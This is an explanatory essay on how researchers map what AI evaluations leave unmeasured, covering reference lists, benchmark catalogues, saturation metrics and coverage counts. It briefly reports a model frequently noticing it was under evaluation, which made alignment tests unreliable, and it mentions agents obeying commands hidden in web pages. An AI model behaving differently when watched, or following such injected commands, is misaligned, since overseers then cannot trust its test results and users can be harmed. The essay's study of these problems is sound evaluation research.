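# Mapping What AI Evaluations Leave Unmeasured

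## What it means for something to be unmeasured

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and governments and customers use them to decide how far to trust it. No collection of tests covers everything, so some researchers study the tests themselves. They gather existing evaluations into a *catalogue*, draw up a *reference list* of capabilities or risks that somebody ought to test, and count how many evaluations address each entry on the list. The resulting table or chart is a *gap map*, which shows where the search found many tests and where it found none. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which tests count towards each cell and what an empty cell means.

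### The basic terms

People in the field disagree on what "evaluation" covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes a narrow use, which includes only tests of the model and its outputs, and a broad one, which adds studies of how a deployed system affects users or society. The broad use suits mapping better because a catalogue based on the narrow one would exclude studies of users by definition. In the broad sense, an *evaluation* is any systematic assessment of an AI system's behavior or effects, such as a month-long study of nurses who work with a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also uses a broad definition, which covers audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

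A *benchmark* is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that researchers can compare models. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, is a well-known example.

A *capability* is something a model can do when it tries or when somebody asks, such as finding a security hole in a program. A *propensity* is something a model tends to do whether or not anybody asks, such as inventing a court case while summarizing the law. The two need different tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats misalignment as a propensity, defining a misaligned AI as one that tends to use its capabilities against what people intend or value. A large catalogue of capability tests could therefore leave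 misalignment almost entirely unmeasured.

*Modality* is the form of a model's input or output: text, image, audio, video or physical action. An evaluation can present the same arithmetic problem as typed text, a photograph of a blackboard or speech. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting evaluations, therefore separates modality from capability. In this example, arithmetic is the capability, and the photograph is only one way to test it.

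*Coverage* is the number of evaluations, or test questions, in a catalogue that address a given entry on the reference list. If 12 evaluations out of 300 deal with privacy leaks, the coverage of privacy leaks is 12. The unit matters because a benchmark with 5,000 questions about privacy leaks adds 1 to the count if we count evaluations, but 5,000 if we count questions.

### Five situations that all go by the name of "gap"

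Somebody who complains that "nobody measures this" may have any of five situations in mind, and the remedy differs for each.

**No evaluation exists.** *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which checked a set of benchmarks against EU requirements, found no questions on a model's ability to do AI research. The obvious remedy is to build a test, but the finding applies only to the benchmarks checked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, lists machine-learning research among the domains that Google DeepMind covers. Some testing may well go on outside the public benchmarks.

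**An evaluation exists, but developers do not use it or do not report the results.** The same review found that developers typically monitor two to four risk domains and rarely explain why they leave out the rest. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on giving their reasons. Scores on ordinary capability tests can be missing too. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published score on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, the two benchmarks on which Indian models do best. It attributes many such gaps to reporting choices rather than poor performance. A score may be missing because the test has become too easy, or because of cost or marketing, and the gap alone does not show which. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a developer never ran a test or ran it and withheld the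 result.

**The condition is present in the task, but nobody scores it separately.** A customer-service test might run to forty messages but score only whether the refund went through. Nobody would learn from that score whether the model had lost track of the customer's first instruction by message thirty. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in its review of 40 benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools. Seven touch on robustness and reliability, but none has it as a primary subject. The review also found no benchmark that tests whether a safety instruction is lost when an agent on a long task summarizes its own history to save space. Where an existing task already triggers that kind of summarizing, adding a check would take much less work than building a new benchmark.

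**The test exists, but only in an unrealistic setting.** Most safety evaluations look at a single reply to a prompt that a researcher wrote, according to reviews cited in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). People use AI differently. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that search access changes a model's output, and argues that benchmarks run through a single access route, which ordinary users seldom use, can't show an organization how the product its users see behaves. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how Google had experts judge whether its Gemini models accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The exercise measured the accuracy of the answers but not what a person with bad intentions could do with the model's help.

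A model may also notice that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being under evaluation so often that Apollo Research, the organization testing it, concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A gap map would still have marked alignment as covered for this model.

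**The test is saturated.** Leading models now score so close together that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ and divide the difference by its standard error, which gives a ratio *R*. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), so it approaches 1 when the difference disappears into the noise. For a test with *n* questions they calculate

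SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

with √*n* where a textbook would have *n*, to stop very large tests from dominating the results.

That substitution greatly affects the index. If the best model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, the formula gives a standard error of about four percentage points, an *R* of about 0.5 and an index of 0.78, which falls in the "high" saturation band. With the ordinary *n*, the standard error shrinks to 0.4 points, *R* rises to about 5, and the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation under their default setting. When they switched to the ordinary *n*, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the finding that nearly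 half of the benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

Saturation is not always a gap. If the test was good and scores are near the ceiling, models may have mastered the task. But five models all stuck at 30% would also get a high saturation index, even though they haven't solved the task. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation, and admit that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

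### A complete gap map: Google DeepMind's review

A team at Google DeepMind produced one of the clearest gap maps, in two versions. Both are now out of date, since even the second stops at December 2023, when the field had barely begun to test AI agents. The later version is still a good first map to look at because its parts are easy to see.

The first version of the catalogue, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), listed the evaluations that the co-authors and reviewers knew about up to 10 October 2023. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used a systematic search instead. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organizations, combining the names of risk areas with the names of major models and words such as "audit" and "impact assessment".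 They also read developers' technical documents, ran a reverse citation search and invited submissions through an online form.

The search covered only English-language publications dated between 1 January 2018 and 15 December 2023. To be included, a publication had to report results from evaluating a generative AI system, meaning one that produces new text, images or other content. An evaluation could be either a set of inputs with a metric or the application of a method such as red-teaming. More than 200 evaluations qualified, and the team did not check their quality.

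The team merged earlier taxonomies of harm into six areas to use as a reference list, though how to choose such a list is a separate problem. The table lists these areas and what each version reported about coverage.

| Harm area | An example from the review | Version of October 2023 | Version of December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | A request for "a house of worship" yields only Christian churches | 83 evaluations, 60 of them text only | 95 evaluations |
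| Misinformation | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon | Not among the thinnest | Not among the thinnest |
| Information and safety | A model leaks private images from its training data | Especially thin | Not among the thinnest |
| Malicious use | Cheap deepfakes in large numbers | Not among the thinnest | Especially thin |
| Human autonomy and integrity | A trusted chatbot nudges a person towards unsafe behavior | Especially thin | Especially thin |
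| Socioeconomic and environmental | Unfair pay for the people who label training data | Especially thin | Especially thin |

The reviewers then coded each evaluation by modality and by how much context it took into account, using three layers: model output, human interaction and wider society. For misinformation, researchers at the first layer test whether the system produces false statements. At the second, they study whether people who use the system come to believe them, and at the third, they study something like public trust in shared media. The papers call the model-output layer "capability", but they use the word loosely to include the reproduction of stereotypes, which is closer to a propensity, and even audits of training data.

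The reviewers found three gaps, of which the *modality gap* was the starkest. In the October version, 75% of evaluations targeted text output. Both versions listed four evaluations of audio and none of video, although systems that generate convincing speech and music already existed. For instance, researchers had documented that speech recognition works worse for some dialects, but the reviewers found no tool for checking whether generated speech has the same fault.

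The zero for video is partly due to the inclusion rules, though. Rauh and colleagues mention existing evaluations of harmful video, but the catalogue excludes them because nobody had yet applied them to a generative system.

The *risk gap* is the uneven coverage of risks shown in the table. Coverage is also uneven within the best-covered row, representation and toxicity. Of its 95 evaluations, 23% measured associations between binary gender and occupation, such as whether a model associates nurses with women. Age, religion, nationality, disability and social class got far less attention. Rauh and colleagues trace part of this to two benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias, designed to study how language models match pronouns to the people they refer to. Developers later reused them as general tests of bias, and researchers who built new tests for images copied the same narrow idea of bias.

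The *context gap* has the most exact figures. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary of the October version, reports that 85.6% of evaluations were at the layer of model output, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact. The imbalance was smaller for autonomy and socioeconomic harms, two of the categories with the fewest evaluations in the table. Researchers have since begun to study interaction using real chat logs and simulated users.

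The two versions provide a rough check on these findings, since their cut-off dates are only two months apart but their search methods differ a lot. The dominance of text, the scarcity of audio and the concentration on model output appear in both. The list of thinnest areas is less stable, with malicious use replacing the information and safety area. New publications could account for some of that change, but the different search method is at least as likely a cause. A claim that one row of a gap map is thinner than its neighbor can easily depend on how the reviewers searched.

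### Who uses a gap map

Weidinger and colleagues address their advice on closing gaps to people who build or fund new evaluations. For a funder deciding where the next grant would add most, the kind of gap matters as much as its size. Paying for a new video dataset makes little sense if somebody could adapt an existing one for a fraction of the cost. Test builders must also choose between adapting and starting afresh, and Winogender is an example of how careless reuse can go wrong.

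Regulators decide whether a developer's test results are enough to show that it has met an obligation, and they also write the rules for testing. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* discusses draft guidelines for automated benchmarks from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, and warns that a narrow focus on accuracy would leave other properties of deployed systems unmeasured. A company or hospital that is about to buy a system can use a map of what evaluations leave unmeasured to find out which trials it will have to run itself, because no published score is relevant to its users.

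The layers of context also help settle who should act. Weidinger and Isaac consider developers best placed to test what a model produces. They assign evaluating human interaction mainly to the companies that build applications, along with designated public authorities, and evaluating effects on society to governments and other public bodies. Under that division, the 5.3% share for systemic impact is at least partly for public institutions to address.

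### What an empty cell means

An empty cell means that the reviewers found no test there, not that models are weak or dangerous in that area. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that evaluation gaps in general create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists. Weidinger and colleagues went somewhat too far when they called the absence of evaluations "a clear signal" that nobody could currently evaluate the risk in question. A year later, Rauh and colleagues wrote more carefully that such harms often go unassessed or that the assessments go unreported.

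*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. So even if a cell contained twenty tests and the models failed all of them, that would not establish that the capability is absent.

Other risks have no cell in a gap map because they were never on its reference list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) analyzed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most of them test predefined risks with predetermined triggers, which it warns may produce unwarranted confidence. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares the problem to clinical trials that were sound but provided no information about patients they had not enrolled. In a current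 open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), Gaikwad found harms that appeared under non-English prompts and that English benchmarks miss. A gap map with no column for language would have marked those harms as covered.

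## Choosing the list of things that ought to be measured

A gap exists only relative to a list, since a missing test goes unnoticed if its subject was never on the reference list.

Published lists differ enough that the choice of list matters. *The AI risk repository* (2024) checked existing documents on AI risk against 24 kinds of risk. The median document discussed 8 of them, and the range was 1 to 20. Using a typical document as the reference list would therefore have left out two thirds of the risks. The number of lists to choose from also keeps growing, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies in the dozens.

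### Laws and company policies

One way to avoid arguing about what matters is to start with the rules that governments and companies have already written. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) collects, by hand, every risk named in eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers. It groups them into 314 specific risks, which fall under 45 categories, then 16 broader ones, then four at the top. For instance, OpenAI forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models covered similar areas and added accounting and government services. The paper puts all of these under "advice in heavily regulated industries", one of the 45 categories.

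*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) checked three existing safety benchmarks against the 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12 categories, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, covered 32. HarmBench's low count is not necessarily a defect, since it focuses on catastrophic risks. Twenty-one categories appeared in at most one of the three benchmarks. None of them covered automated decision-making, such as a bank letting a model decide on a loan, although EU, US and Chinese rules all mention it.

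These numbers are now out of date. Zeng and colleagues later wrote 5,694 prompts that span all 314 risks, so anyone who repeats the count with their benchmark included will get 100%. But the prompts only test whether a model refuses a risky written request, which covers little of a risk like automated decision-making.

The great advantage of a list like this is that somebody is already obliged, or has at least promised, to care about each entry. But laws and policies change. The sources for AIR 2024 included a US executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Laws and policies also cover things that not everybody wants tested. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* warns that covering more categories isn't always good, because entries such as "subverting state power" come from Chinese rules that amount to censorship. "Disrupting social order", one of the categories that Zeng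 and colleagues found missing from all three benchmarks, may not be a gap that every developer should fill.

A more serious problem is that rules about forbidden uses mostly concern what people ask a model to do. AIR 2024 deliberately leaves out developers' frameworks for severe risks, which track dangerous capabilities, because it covers only uses that companies legally prohibit. It therefore includes little about what a model might do without being asked.

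Later reviewers have used other lists. *Bench-2-CoP* used the EU's Code of Practice, which did not exist when AIR 2024 came out. *LITMUS* (2026) takes its risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository is the successor to the 24-risk review above, and its fourth version pools 74 frameworks from governments, companies and academics. Pooling helps catch risks that any one author missed. However, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* points out that the repository keeps equivalent ideas from different frameworks as separate entries. If it lists data leaks under five names, one missing test would appear as five gaps.

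### Human abilities

A list of risks is not much use for finding out what AI can do, and the obvious alternative is a list of human abilities. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has published nine AI Capability Indicators: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, and level 5 covers everything humans can do in that domain. On the manipulation scale, a level 1 robot moves cereal boxes in a warehouse, a level 4 robot unloads a dishwasher, and a level 5 robot helps a person get dressed.

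The levels are the most useful part for mapping gaps. The expert who built the manipulation scale found 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels, but no benchmark that comprehensively covers level 4 or 5. A plain list of nine abilities would have hidden this gap, because manipulation would have counted as covered. Creativity has a similar gap, since existing tests mostly measure whether outputs are effective and varied, which concerns only the lower levels. Language has thousands of tests, but few benchmarks address the full complexity of social interaction, and for robotic intelligence the experts had to rely on literature, workshops and interviews.

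Experts estimated AI capability levels where adequate tests were lacking. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says so, and sets out a plan to identify those levels and start developing new tests in 2027. The published ratings of AI systems date from November 2024 and don't show what current models can do. OECD's *From PISA to AI* already acknowledged that the ratings needed updating for 2025 systems.

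Human abilities are a good basis for the list because they hardly change, so nobody has to rewrite it whenever a new model comes out. They can also be linked to jobs. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* compares the nine indicators with what occupations require, and *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), a European Commission working paper, links 352 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities for a similar purpose.

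AI systems fail in ways that people don't, so a list of human abilities will miss some of what ought to be measured. An office worker who reads a web page seldom obeys commands that a stranger has hidden in the text, but AI agents sometimes do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* counts five benchmarks devoted to this problem. The OECD also leaves abilities that humans lack altogether for a later version.

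Basing the list on "human abilities" also leaves open what to include. The OECD has nine entries and the Commission paper has 14. The OECD also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but left it out of the published set. Any gap map built on the nine will therefore omit consciousness, regardless of what tests exist for it.

### What benchmark papers claim to measure

Both kinds of list so far come from outside the field of AI evaluation. A list can also be built from within the field, by collecting what benchmark papers claim to measure. *RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extracted 14,896 such claims from 13,427 papers. After merging near-duplicates, it had 9,576 concepts, which it grouped by similarity of meaning into 182 categories in 13 families, such as reasoning, coding and multilinguality. The list was a by-product of creating test data for studying how language models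 represent concepts internally.

The number of categories, 182, depends on a setting the researchers chose, so readers can infer less about the field from it than they might expect. The clustering method requires the number of groups to be set in advance, and the researchers chose 200. A language model then named the groups, proposed mergers and flagged concepts that did not fit, and a final audit left 182. If the researchers had chosen 50 groups, the same papers would have produced a list of about 50 categories or fewer.

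The bigger problem is that this kind of list cannot reveal what nobody has thought to test. Every category is there because at least one paper claimed to measure something in it, so counting those same papers against the list will always show 100% coverage. For example, an agent can lose its safety instructions when it summarizes its own history. Without a benchmark for this, no paper contributes the concept and the list has no category for it, so no cell is left empty to show the gap. Even a skill that only one paper measures can easily get lost in a larger neighboring category.

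A dataset may also fail to measure the ability named in its label. A language model proposed 378 matches between datasets and categories. Human reviewers examined 64 and rejected 25, including one that matched a mathematics competition to "creative divergent ideation". The sample text for "uncertainty metacognition" is still a school arithmetic problem about the price of a pen, which tests that ability only if someone also asks the model how sure it is.

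For their experiments, Li and colleagues kept only the 94 categories that they could test with plain text and enough public data. That made sense for their purpose, but a gap map that used the shorter list would leave out image understanding and most agent tasks from the start.

A list like this is still useful because it shows where tests are concentrated and names abilities that other lists leave out.

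### Lists with layers

A list can also have layers, with broad domains divided into narrower skills. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, built one with 14 domains and 91 subskills. They began with textbooks on cognitive psychology and neuroscience, and ten research assistants then searched fifty years of literature for definitions and subskills. The team dropped abilities with no counterpart in a language model, such as fine motor control, and kept cultural competence and moral reasoning because models now work in settings where these matter.

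They applied the list to 15,934 papers about language models from four large conferences between 2023 and 2025. These were research papers of all kinds, not just benchmarks, so the results describe what researchers study rather than which tests exist. In the median domain, 97.9% of the papers that directly studied it covered its most popular subskill. Of the papers on attention, 99.3% looked at selective attention (the ability to ignore distractions), but only 21.9% looked at staying focused for a long time. All 100 papers on moral reasoning covered moral judgment, but only 11 covered acting on that judgment, a gap that a list with a single row for moral reasoning would hide.

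The 97.9% is weaker evidence of narrow research than it sounds, because a paper can count towards several subskills at once. In semantic language skills, the top subskill appears in 91.4% of papers, but the third still appears in 84.6%, so research there isn't narrow. Some popular subskills are also so general that almost any paper would qualify, such as "feature extraction & pattern recognition", which appears in 99.2% of perception papers. A steep drop after the first subskill, as in attention and moral reasoning, is a better sign of a hidden gap.

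The labels also deserve some caution. Three language models coded every paper, and a fourth settled the 8,583 cases where they disagreed too much. Two human experts coded a sample of 50 papers and reached a kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the experts labelled only the domains, so their check doesn't cover the subskill labels behind the most striking results.

Fang and colleagues' list includes "sensory signal transduction" as a subskill of perception, defined as turning physical input into neural activity. There is no obvious way to test a language model for this, so a gap map would always show it as unmeasured. The list's domains also differ greatly in size. Social reasoning and planning have 14 subskills each, while attention and moral reasoning have three each. A catalogue with no tests of social reasoning or planning would miss 14% of the domains but 31% of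 the subskills.

### How the level of detail changes the result

The choice of list can matter a lot. Suppose a school wants to know whether existing benchmarks cover what an AI tutor should be able to do. It lists five domains with four skills each, and finds ten benchmarks that each test a single skill.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Skills with a test | Skills without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking work | 4 | Math answers | Essays, diagrams, spoken answers |
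| Explaining | 3 | Worked solutions, simpler wording | Follow-up questions, finding a better example |
| Setting exercises | 2 | Fitting the syllabus, varying the difficulty | Adapting to dyslexia, timing revision |
| Spotting confusion | 1 | Naming the mistake | Noticing guesses, noticing boredom, tracing a mistake to an earlier lesson |
| Keeping pupils safe | 0 | None | Signs of abuse, self-harm, bullying, requests for personal details |

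Four of the five domains on the coarse list have at least one benchmark, so coverage is 80%. On the fine list, 6 of the 20 items have one, so coverage is 30%. Both are correct, but a company selling AI tutors will probably quote the higher figure.

When all domains have the same number of skills, coverage on the fine list of skills cannot exceed coverage on the coarse list of domains. Suppose there are *D* domains with *m* skills each, and *c* of the domains have a benchmark. Then at most *cm* of the *Dm* skills can have one, so fine coverage is at most *c*/*D*. When domains have different numbers of skills, fine coverage can be higher. For example, if one domain has nine skills, all tested, and another has a single untested skill, coverage is 50% on the coarse list and 90% on the fine one.

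A very long list also limits the share that benchmarks can cover. Ten benchmarks that each test one thing can cover at most ten entries, which is half of the school's list but only 3% of a list with 314 risks. Zeng and colleagues chose the level with 45 categories as a balance between too broad and too specific, which seems reasonable. But SALAD-Bench's 71% applies only to that level, and it would probably have been higher with the 16 broader categories and lower with all 314 risks.

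The same thing happens with real data. In the review of 40 agent-safety benchmarks, nine of the ten broad risk categories (90%) have at least one benchmark mainly devoted to them. Risks from several agents working together have the most, with nine benchmarks. Yet none of these benchmarks tests cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads through the others, even though the review's definition of the category includes this risk.

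### Rules for choosing a list

1. Start from the decision that the map is supposed to inform. A developer that has to show it complies with EU law needs a list drawn from that law. A ministry that wants to know which jobs AI could do needs a list of abilities or work tasks.

2. Prefer a list that somebody else maintains, and record which version you used. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts benchmarks by 41 work activities from the US Department of Labor and then links these to 38 areas of banking from an industry standard, partly to avoid the selection bias of homemade lists. Somebody still has to decide which benchmark belongs to which activity, but reviewers can't quietly leave out an awkward row.

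3. Compare the list with one from a different kind of source, and add what is missing before counting. A list of abilities needs checking against a list of risks, or propensities will drop out. No comparison will turn up risks that nobody has thought of, for which *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* at least reserves a place in its grid of known and unknown risks.

4. Merge duplicates, and remove rows that no test of an AI system could ever fill.

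5. Split a row if a model could plausibly do well on one half and badly on the other. Hate speech is a good candidate: Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refused to write it about age, while many were much more willing when the target was gender or occupation. If nobody would act differently on the two halves, leave the row whole.

6. Fix the level of detail before looking at the counts, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the level that gives the more striking number. Then publish the results at two levels, with the raw counts: "4 of 5 domains, 6 of 20 skills" is much harder to misuse than "80%".

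## Collecting the evaluations to be mapped

Once reviewers have a reference list, they need evaluations to compare with it. They can search the literature, go through conference proceedings, read what developers publish about their models, ask people to submit evaluations, or use an existing index, but each method misses some evaluations.

### Where to look

A keyword search, like the one Rauh and colleagues ran for Google DeepMind, can find journal articles and policy reports as well as computer science papers, but only those that use the reviewers' vocabulary. A search for "sycophancy" would miss a study of chatbots that flatter their users if it used the term "opinion matching" instead.

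Reading everything from the main conferences avoids having to choose keywords. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026), a study of organizational work, used a language model to classify about 66,000 conference papers by title and abstract. The model picked out 6,181 whose main contribution was a new benchmark, evaluation dataset or test environment. This method misses tests that take up one section of a paper about something else, and tests that companies announce in a blog post and never submit to a conference.

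Model cards, which describe a new model and its test results, are the most detailed documents in which developers report their tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, used release announcements instead, and found 231 benchmarks in 139 releases from 11 developers in 2025. They left out model cards because they wanted to know how companies advertise their models to the public. But a gap map based on announcements alone would probably show less safety testing than there is, since developers report much of it in model cards.

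An open call can turn up work that no search would find, but only from people who hear about it and have a reason to respond. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest current example, a shared repository that held results for 2,273 benchmarks on 4 May 2026. Its format works best for text tests of a single model and only partly supports multimodal and multi-agent tests. If the repository contains few of those, the format may be part of the reason.

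### The first large catalogues

The early catalogues depended on Papers with Code, a website launched in 2018 that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked the results on each benchmark. Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues turned the site's data into the Intelligence Task Ontology, a structured catalogue with 26,495 results on 3,633 benchmark datasets (*A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks*, 2021). They sorted the tasks into 1,100 classes, such as answering questions about an image.

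Two experts spent several months cleaning the data. Contributors to the website had entered more than 800 different names for scoring metrics, including over 60 variants for a single metric. The experts also allowed a task to belong to more than one branch of the catalogue. Answering questions about an image, for instance, counts as both language and vision, so the branch counts add up to more than the true total.

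*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) used a later version to study 3,765 vision and language benchmarks. Many had hardly any users, and only 51% had results from three or more points in time. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

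To study saturation, Ott and colleagues grouped benchmarks by how the best score had changed over time. Of 1,079 score curves, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before a sudden jump. About a third of the curves, though not of all benchmarks, fit the saturation pattern. A curve needed at least five record scores over at least a year to be included, which left 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the catalogue. A curve can also flatten because progress has stalled or researchers have lost interest.

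The finding about unused benchmarks depends on how complete Papers with Code was, which Ott and colleagues checked. They picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. In a random sample of 365 citing papers, 14 reported a new record score, which suggests about 291 such papers in all. Papers with Code included 95, about a third.

That third is a rough figure because it is based on only 14 papers, and the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 54%. The researchers chose their sample size to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.8% they were trying to estimate. Even so, many benchmarks that looked abandoned may have had users whose results never reached the website. The check also started from datasets that Papers with Code already listed, so it could not detect a benchmark that was missing altogether.

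### What replaced Papers with Code

Papers with Code joined Facebook AI in 2019 with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". Facebook, by then renamed Meta, shut it down without notice on 24–25 July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on a rival index. The address soon redirected to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and 9,327 leaderboards were no longer available there. Volunteers saved copies of much of the data, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists historical benchmark tables among the material that nobody can fully recover.

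Several other indexes now serve some of its functions. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. Hugging Face introduced Community Evals the same month (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer on top of Every Eval Ever that matches names and flags missing information. The research organization Epoch AI runs a Benchmarking Hub that combines its own results with other people's. Niels Rogge started a new Papers with Code at Hugging Face in May (*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, 2026).

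| Index | How a benchmark gets in | What a map based on it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub | Epoch AI selects challenging, widely used tests | Easy or little-known tests |
| Community Evals | The owner of a dataset on Hugging Face registers it | Tests whose owners keep them elsewhere |
| Every Eval Ever | Somebody contributes results in the shared format | Multimodal and multi-agent tests |
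| Evaluation Cards | Mostly through Every Eval Ever | Tests in languages other than English |
| The new Papers with Code | AI agents extract results from papers, and Rogge checks them | Tests of models outside Hugging Face's own software library, where the work began |

None of these is a full replacement. The new Papers with Code had about 3,000 "evals" (apparently individual results) after its first week, compared with 26,495 in the Intelligence Task Ontology five years earlier. Epoch AI deliberately keeps its hub small, and its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks that feed its overall index of AI capabilities.

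Anybody who builds a gap map on one of these indexes should save a dated copy, since the index may not last and there is often no backup elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in their collection.

### Everything, or what people pay attention to

Reviewers also have to decide whether to collect every evaluation that exists or only the ones that people in the field notice. A catalogue of everything shows whether anybody has built a test for a given topic, so an empty cell is a reason to consider building one. A catalogue of prominent tests shows whether people can learn anything about the topic from the results they see. An empty cell there may only mean that a good test exists but needs more users.

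Barres and colleagues collected 522 prominent benchmarks and a much more inclusive selection, then compared the two. They found that tests with organizational content exist but are rarely prominent. A funder relying on the prominent sample alone might have paid to build a test that already existed.

"Prominent" needs a definition, because the choice greatly affects which evaluations are included. For their model-card group, Barres and colleagues kept benchmarks that at least two of five developers had reported. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements they studied had each been used by only one developer, so a two-developer rule would leave about 85. It would also disadvantage new tests, which developers have had little time to adopt.

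I would expect most funders to need the broad catalogue and most buyers to need the prominent one.

### Rules that change the count

The inclusion rules determine what population the catalogue describes. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the influence and code quality of safety benchmarks, covers 31 benchmark papers and calls them a census because it included every paper that qualified.

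*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 safety benchmarks, while *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) covers 31 papers. Both counts can be right, but a gap map based on the 31 papers would have many more empty cells than one based on the 210 benchmarks.

Cut-off dates also create apparent gaps. Ott and colleagues labelled a benchmark "disbanded" if it had no further results from a given year onwards, and they found the most disbanded benchmarks in 2021. They suspected this was partly because their data ended soon afterwards, before some of those benchmarks could reappear. Similarly, a catalogue that ends in October will miss tests that researchers built during the summer but had not yet published.

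Duplicates make an area look better covered than it is. Baack and colleagues treated variants as one benchmark unless the test worked differently. For example, they counted "HumanEval" and "HumanEval Pass@1" once because the two differ only in how they state the score. Every Eval Ever keeps each run as a separate record and leaves merging to users of the data. Reuel and colleagues arrange results in five levels: family, composite (a named bundle of benchmarks), benchmark, split (a part of a benchmark, such as the algebra questions) and metric. Their collection has 635 benchmarks but only 62 families. If a subject has twelve tests from one family, reviewers should probably report both the number of tests and the number of families.

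The languages a reviewer searches in and the developers they choose also affect which evaluations a catalogue includes. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that English-language benchmarks are over-represented in their collection. A reviewer who wants to know whether anybody tests medical advice in Chinese has to search in Chinese. Barres and colleagues read model cards from five developers, all American, whereas four of the 11 developers in the study by Baack and colleagues are Chinese.

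### Estimating what a search missed

Reviewers can estimate how much they missed by searching twice. Suppose one team finds 120 evaluations, another team finds 90, and 60 of these are the same. The first team therefore found 60 of the second team's 90, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of everything there was to find, the total is

*N* ≈ (120 × 90) / 60 = 180

Together the teams have 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different evaluations out of an estimated 120 × 90 / 60 = 180, so about 30 are still missing. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

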